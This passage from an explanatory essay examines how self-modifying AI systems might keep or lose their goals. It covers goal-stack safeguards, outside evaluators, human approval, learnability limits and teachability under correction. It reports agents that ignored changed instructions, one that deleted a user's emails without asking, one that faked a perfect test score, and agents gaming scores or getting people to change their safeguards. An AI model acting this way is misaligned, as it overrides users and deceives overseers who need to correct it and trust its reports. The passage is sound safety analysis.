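This is higher than $w$ whenever $w$ is below one half. Undirected change is therefore harmful if the designers probably got the objective right, and helpful if they probably got it wrong. The table compares undirected change with changes by human overseers, using hypothetical figures and a 20% starting chance that the objective is wrong.

| Who can replace the objective | Chance of correcting a wrong objective | Chance of spoiling a right objective | Final chance of a wrong objective |
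|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The system, without a reliable standard | 15% | 15% | 29% |
| Overseers | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |

The overseers do best here only because the example assumes that they usually recognize a mistake. If they spoiled right objectives and corrected wrong ones as often as the system does, their row would be identical to the system's.

Accepting human revision can also change a system's highest standard. If the battery system's highest standard is to improve car batteries and its engineers tell it to work on solar panels instead, accepting the instruction replaces that standard. The engineers could avoid this by making "do what the engineers want" the highest standard from the start, so that switching to solar panels would be a lower-level change. But the system would then follow any instructions it received, including those from someone who had taken control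 of the engineers' account.

The stability of a goal is not all that matters. By that measure alone, the trading agents that kept pursuing profit after the experimenters changed their instructions would look safer than the ones that switched.

Correction also requires a working way to intervene. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent, which began deleting emails from its user's inbox after a process that shortened its memory discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The user could not stop it remotely. The agent's task had not changed, but it had lost a restriction on how to do it.

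Even when people make the final decision, the system may have influenced it. Sheth and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people gradually adapt their preferences to what an AI system produces, instead of the system adapting to theirs. The formula for an expired certificate does not capture this, because it uses one fixed observer model for both earlier and later artifacts. Armstrong and colleagues' condition for an uninfluenceable learning process is more useful here, because it rules out actions that shape what people come to want. If the battery system showed its engineers only the results that made a new objective look attractive, it would in effect have chosen the change they then made.

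## Can the top-level objective be held fixed while everything below it changes?

Keeping the text of a top-level objective fixed is easy. The battery system's engineers could write "find materials that make better car batteries" in a file that the system cannot edit. It is harder to ensure that the changing subgoals, criteria and code still serve that objective. Designers can combine several safeguards for this.

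| Safeguard | What stays fixed | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Layered goal stack | Safety rules and founding mission | A wrong judgement that a new subgoal fits the mission |
| Anchor | A body of labelled results | Cases unlike those in the anchor |
| Rules restored every round | The wording of the instructions | Notes, code and earlier actions that carry over |
| Evaluator outside the workspace | The scoring program and hidden tests | False evidence that the system supplies |
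| Human approval | The need for a person's consent | Too many requests, or misleading ones |

### Goal stacks

Yang's design for Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving (SARSI) agents sets explicit rules about who may change which goal. ("Self-aware" means only that the agent keeps a checked record of its identity, abilities and limits.) At the top of its five layers, the safety constitution might forbid the battery system from using computers without permission. The founding mission would be to find better battery materials, and the owner's goal might narrow this to cells for small cars. Below these are an improvement objective drawn from experience, such as predicting fires more accurately, and the current task, such as testing a coating.

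The agent may adopt a new subgoal without asking the owner only if the subgoal stays within the existing goals, needs no new permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget, and can be reversed. The owner has to approve any change to the founding mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the limit on the agent's autonomy or its effects on the outside world. The battery system could therefore start a month's work on sodium compounds by itself, but it would need approval to collect useless compounds for their novelty. An idle agent may only do maintenance within its mission, such as replaying failed tasks.

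Changes to the agent's own prompts or code must pass further checks. A new version must beat the old one by a set margin on tasks withheld from the agent, meet a safety threshold, and leave the owner able to restore the old version. The agent cannot alter the thresholds.

SARSI is a proposal without a reported trial. One of the hypotheses Yang lists for testing is that outside checks will let through fewer bad changes than an agent's own judgement. A program can check permissions and budgets, but it is harder to check whether a subgoal falls within the mission. If the battery system comes to count supercapacitors as batteries, a project on supercapacitors will look like an ordinary subgoal. Yang also concedes that an agent may exploit conditions that hidden tests do not cover.

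### Anchors and epochs

Testing each new fire-safety judge on the 500 burned cells ensures that no accepted judge does worse on those cells than its predecessor, but an accepted judge could still do worse on cells unlike them.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out what such a test can establish for agents that edit their own prompts, code and tools while the language model stays the same. The reward is fixed, and the test tasks come from the same distribution as the users' tasks. The main danger is that an edit repairs some failures but breaks things that used to work. An edit is still an improvement overall if

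$$L > (1-Z)\,\delta,$$

where $Z$ is the agent's failure rate, $L$ is what the edit gains on failed tasks, averaged over all tasks, and $\delta$ is the largest average change allowed on tasks that the agent already did well. If the agent fails 20% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.02, the repairs must add more than $0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.016$ to the average reward. The test also has to allow for measurement error. If every accepted edit clears this bar, the guaranteed gains add up over the run, with high probability.

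The same allowances limit how much improvement the rule can confirm. Suppose each task is pass or fail, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the allowances for error total 0.03. Once the failure rate falls below about 7.6%, the rule cannot confirm another improvement, because the remaining failures are too few to outweigh the losses the rule must assume. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's own losses can confirm improvements beyond this point, so the limit comes partly from the method of checking.

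This result assumes that future tasks resemble current ones. Cai and colleagues extend it to changing tasks by subtracting a penalty for how much the tasks have changed. An open-ended system may keep taking on unfamiliar tasks, so the penalty could eventually exceed the guaranteed gains.

Some designs divide the run into epochs, during which the criteria stay the same. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, considers new evaluators only at checkpoints. Every candidate within an epoch faces the same test, so their scores are comparable. Epochs don't fill gaps in the anchor, but the break between them is a natural time to do so. The laboratory could burn 100 sodium cells before the next epoch begins, but only if someone notices that the system has moved to sodium and decides that the extra cells are worth burning.

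### Restored rules, outside evaluators and human approval

Restoring the original instructions before each round protects against edits that accumulate unnoticed. Liang and colleagues did this with their coding agents' values in the main experiments. Each restoration would also have removed the instructions that an OpenClaw agent was adding to its own configuration file every night. But restoring the instructions does not reset the agent's notes, code or memory. In the trading experiments, some models kept pursuing profit after the experimenters had rewritten their system prompt, apparently because their earlier actions influenced them more than the new prompt did. The designers could also erase the record of those actions, but the system would lose whatever it had learned from them.

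Yang puts the evaluator, permissions, audit log and shutdown control under a separate administrative account, and on a separate machine where the risk is high. If a rule is missing or the evaluator is uncertain, permission is denied. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version for their hyperagents, running the agents' code in containers with a restricted workspace and no general internet access, keeping the final test tasks out of reach, and logging every change. They note that hiding the test tasks prevents leaks but does not stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on.

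Distance also does not protect an evaluator that relies on the system's own reports. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that faked a perfect score did not change the checking program, only the marks that the program looked for. With the battery system, the laboratory could avoid this problem by burning the cells itself instead of relying on the system's account of a fire test.

People can also approve each change before it takes effect. MOSS, a system described by Cai and colleagues, lets agents such as OpenClaw rewrite their own source code. It tests changes against failures that occurred in use, requires the user's approval before deployment, and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. Even an approved change may fix the failures that prompted it but make the agent worse at other tasks.

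Approval also becomes less reliable as changes multiply. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes a week, 5% of them are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones. Five harmful changes get through each week, and a tired reviewer would miss more. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that current safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable. They are warning about future systems, and describe their own experiments as staying within safe research boundaries.

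### When improvement destroys learning

A system can keep its top-level objective and still edit itself until it can no longer learn reliably. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proves a result of this kind for agents that learn to predict. In its model, the agent accepts an edit when it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility. That utility may reward fitting the data seen so far, which is not the same as accuracy on new cases.

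The result depends on capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit. The paper measures it by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the battery system uses one measurement, such as charging temperature, to predict whether a cell will catch fire, and predicts a fire wherever a polynomial curve is above zero. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so it can produce any pattern of fires for two cells at different temperatures, but not "fire, no fire, fire" for three. Curves of degree $d$ cross zero at most $d$ times and have a capacity of $d+1$. A curve of degree 499 could therefore match any results for 500 cells at different temperatures, even results assigned by coin toss, so a perfect match would be no evidence that it can predict the result for another cell.

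If the system may raise the degree by one whenever this improves the fit, every step can look sensible, yet the family of curves it could reach has no limit. The theorem concerns this whole reachable family, written $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$. An agent can be sure of getting close to the best predictor in the family with enough data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K \quad\text{for some finite } K.$$

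With a finite $K$, the amount of data needed grows with $K$. Without one, no fixed amount is enough for every possible source.

The theorem does not imply that every self-improving agent will cross this line. To prove that an agent will cross it, the paper assumes that the utility rewards capacity itself and that the agent can always make an edit that raises capacity without worsening the fit. Without a reward for capacity, an agent may still cross the line if nothing stops it.

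The proposed safeguard has two conditions. All predictors that the agent may adopt must lie in a family with a capacity cap, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. The new predictor must also lower the validation error by more than a margin of $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ covers chance and $\tau$ is the real improvement required. Up to a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/p)}{n}}$$

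for $n$ validation cases and an acceptable probability of error $p$. If the constant is 1, $K$ is 10 and $p$ is 5%, then 500 burned cells give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.16. An edit would have to cut the error rate by more than 32 percentage points. With 50,000 cells, just over 3 points plus $\tau$ would be enough.

Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so the number of accepted edits is limited. If a system starts with an error rate of 30%, can reach 10% at best, and uses a $\tau$ of 2 points, it can make at most ten accepted edits. More data would allow a higher cap and further edits, so an endless run would need an endless supply of labelled results.

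These guarantees cover the worst case, and large neural networks often predict well even when their capacity is far too high for such a guarantee to apply. The paper acknowledges this but argues that such results offer no assurance for a system that keeps enlarging itself. The proofs also assume that the data come from one unchanging source. Measuring the capacity of an agent that edits its prompts, tools and memory together is an open problem, and limiting the capacity of each part separately may not limit the capacity of the whole agent.

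The safeguard also needs protection from the agent, which might gain by loosening the cap. Any rule for changing the safeguard would need protection too. The paper suggests making the safeguard immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to preserve the cap, but does not claim to have solved this regress.

### Will corrections still work?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply their result to human oversight in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any edits it is allowed to make, it can still absorb corrections and apply them to new cases. They argue that an agent can lose this ability without resisting correction. If its capacity has outgrown the number of corrections, it can treat each one as an exception. For example, if the engineers correct the battery system's verdicts on 20 sodium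 cells, the system might memorize those corrections and judge the next sodium cell as badly as before.

They describe two other ways an agent could lose teachability. It might give corrections less weight when it updates itself, or discard concepts that a correction needs but its task does not. A capacity cap would not prevent the loss of concepts. A judge that can only answer "safe" has a capacity of zero. Under the theorem, it is perfectly learnable because it is the only judge in its family and therefore the best one, but no correction could teach it to recognize a fire hazard.

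Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on synthetic data. One learner stopped training at a set budget, while an otherwise identical one continued to 2.4 times that budget. Their accuracy on familiar data was almost the same (91.7% and 91.5%), but the gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. After both learners received the same limited corrective training, accuracy on held-out correction data improved by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second.

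That difference is much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points around the two figures. Neither learner edited itself, and both used the same family of models, so the experiment did not test the capacity theorem. Wang and colleagues call it a toy illustration and do not claim it validates the idea for advanced systems.

Wang and colleagues propose testing directly how the system responds to correction. Engineers would give it a small batch of corrections and check whether its behaviour also improves on related cases. They would reject self-edits that reduced this response below a minimum, and reserve part of the model's capacity for corrections so that ordinary training could not use it up. This could reduce performance, which Wang and colleagues accept in high-stakes systems, comparing the reserve to a car's braking distance.

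### The case against fixing anything

Goertzel doubts that unchangeable parts will hold in systems at or above human ability, because the parts that can adapt will often find ways around them. A capable system could also get people or other AI systems to change what it cannot change itself, by asking, bribing or bargaining. He thinks human goals are too ambiguous and changeable for an exact copy of them to be coherent. Having AI systems guard one another does not solve this, because the guards need suitable motives too. These are reasons to expect fixed parts to fail eventually, but they do not show how soon, or that a safeguard is useless before then.

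He proposes giving the system a metagoal, such as keeping each change to its goals smaller than the last by a factor $c$. To argue that this produces stability, he uses the contraction mapping theorem. He treats the whole system, including its goals, as a probability distribution over possible states, and $F$ is the operation that turns one period's distribution into the next period's. A contraction is an operation that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Moving halfway to 10 is a contraction, and repeating it leads toward 10 whether one starts at 0 or at 100. If $F$ is a contraction on average, the system should settle into one stable pattern.

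The metagoal does not make $F$ a contraction, however. For example, if goals are points on a line, one system could start at 0 and another at 100, and both could move up by 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on. Each satisfies the metagoal for any $c$ between ½ and 1, but they approach 2 and 102, still 100 apart. If $F$ were a contraction, the result would be worse for anyone who cared about the original goal, because all systems would eventually settle into the same pattern, whatever goals they started with.

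Goertzel also proposes metagoals for moderated change. The system estimates how far its goals could plausibly move in a given period and steers that estimate toward a target, so the goals can keep changing at a limited pace. Another version, for systems with enough computing power to simulate many variants of themselves before choosing an edit, caps each change of goals. It relies on a different theorem, which requires small changes in the system's past to have small effects on its future. He argues that a flexible system would usually meet the theorem's conditions, but he only sketches the proofs and reports no experiments.

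Goertzel lists several ways his argument for stability could fail. The system might spend too little effort on the metagoal, random events might disturb its goals faster than it can stabilize them, or the measure of distance might miss the differences that matter. He also allows that self-modification might eventually work around the metagoal, which is close to his objection to unchangeable parts. If the metagoal and the measure of distance can change too, the system can change any part of itself, and its stability depends on each version choosing to keep the next one close to itself.
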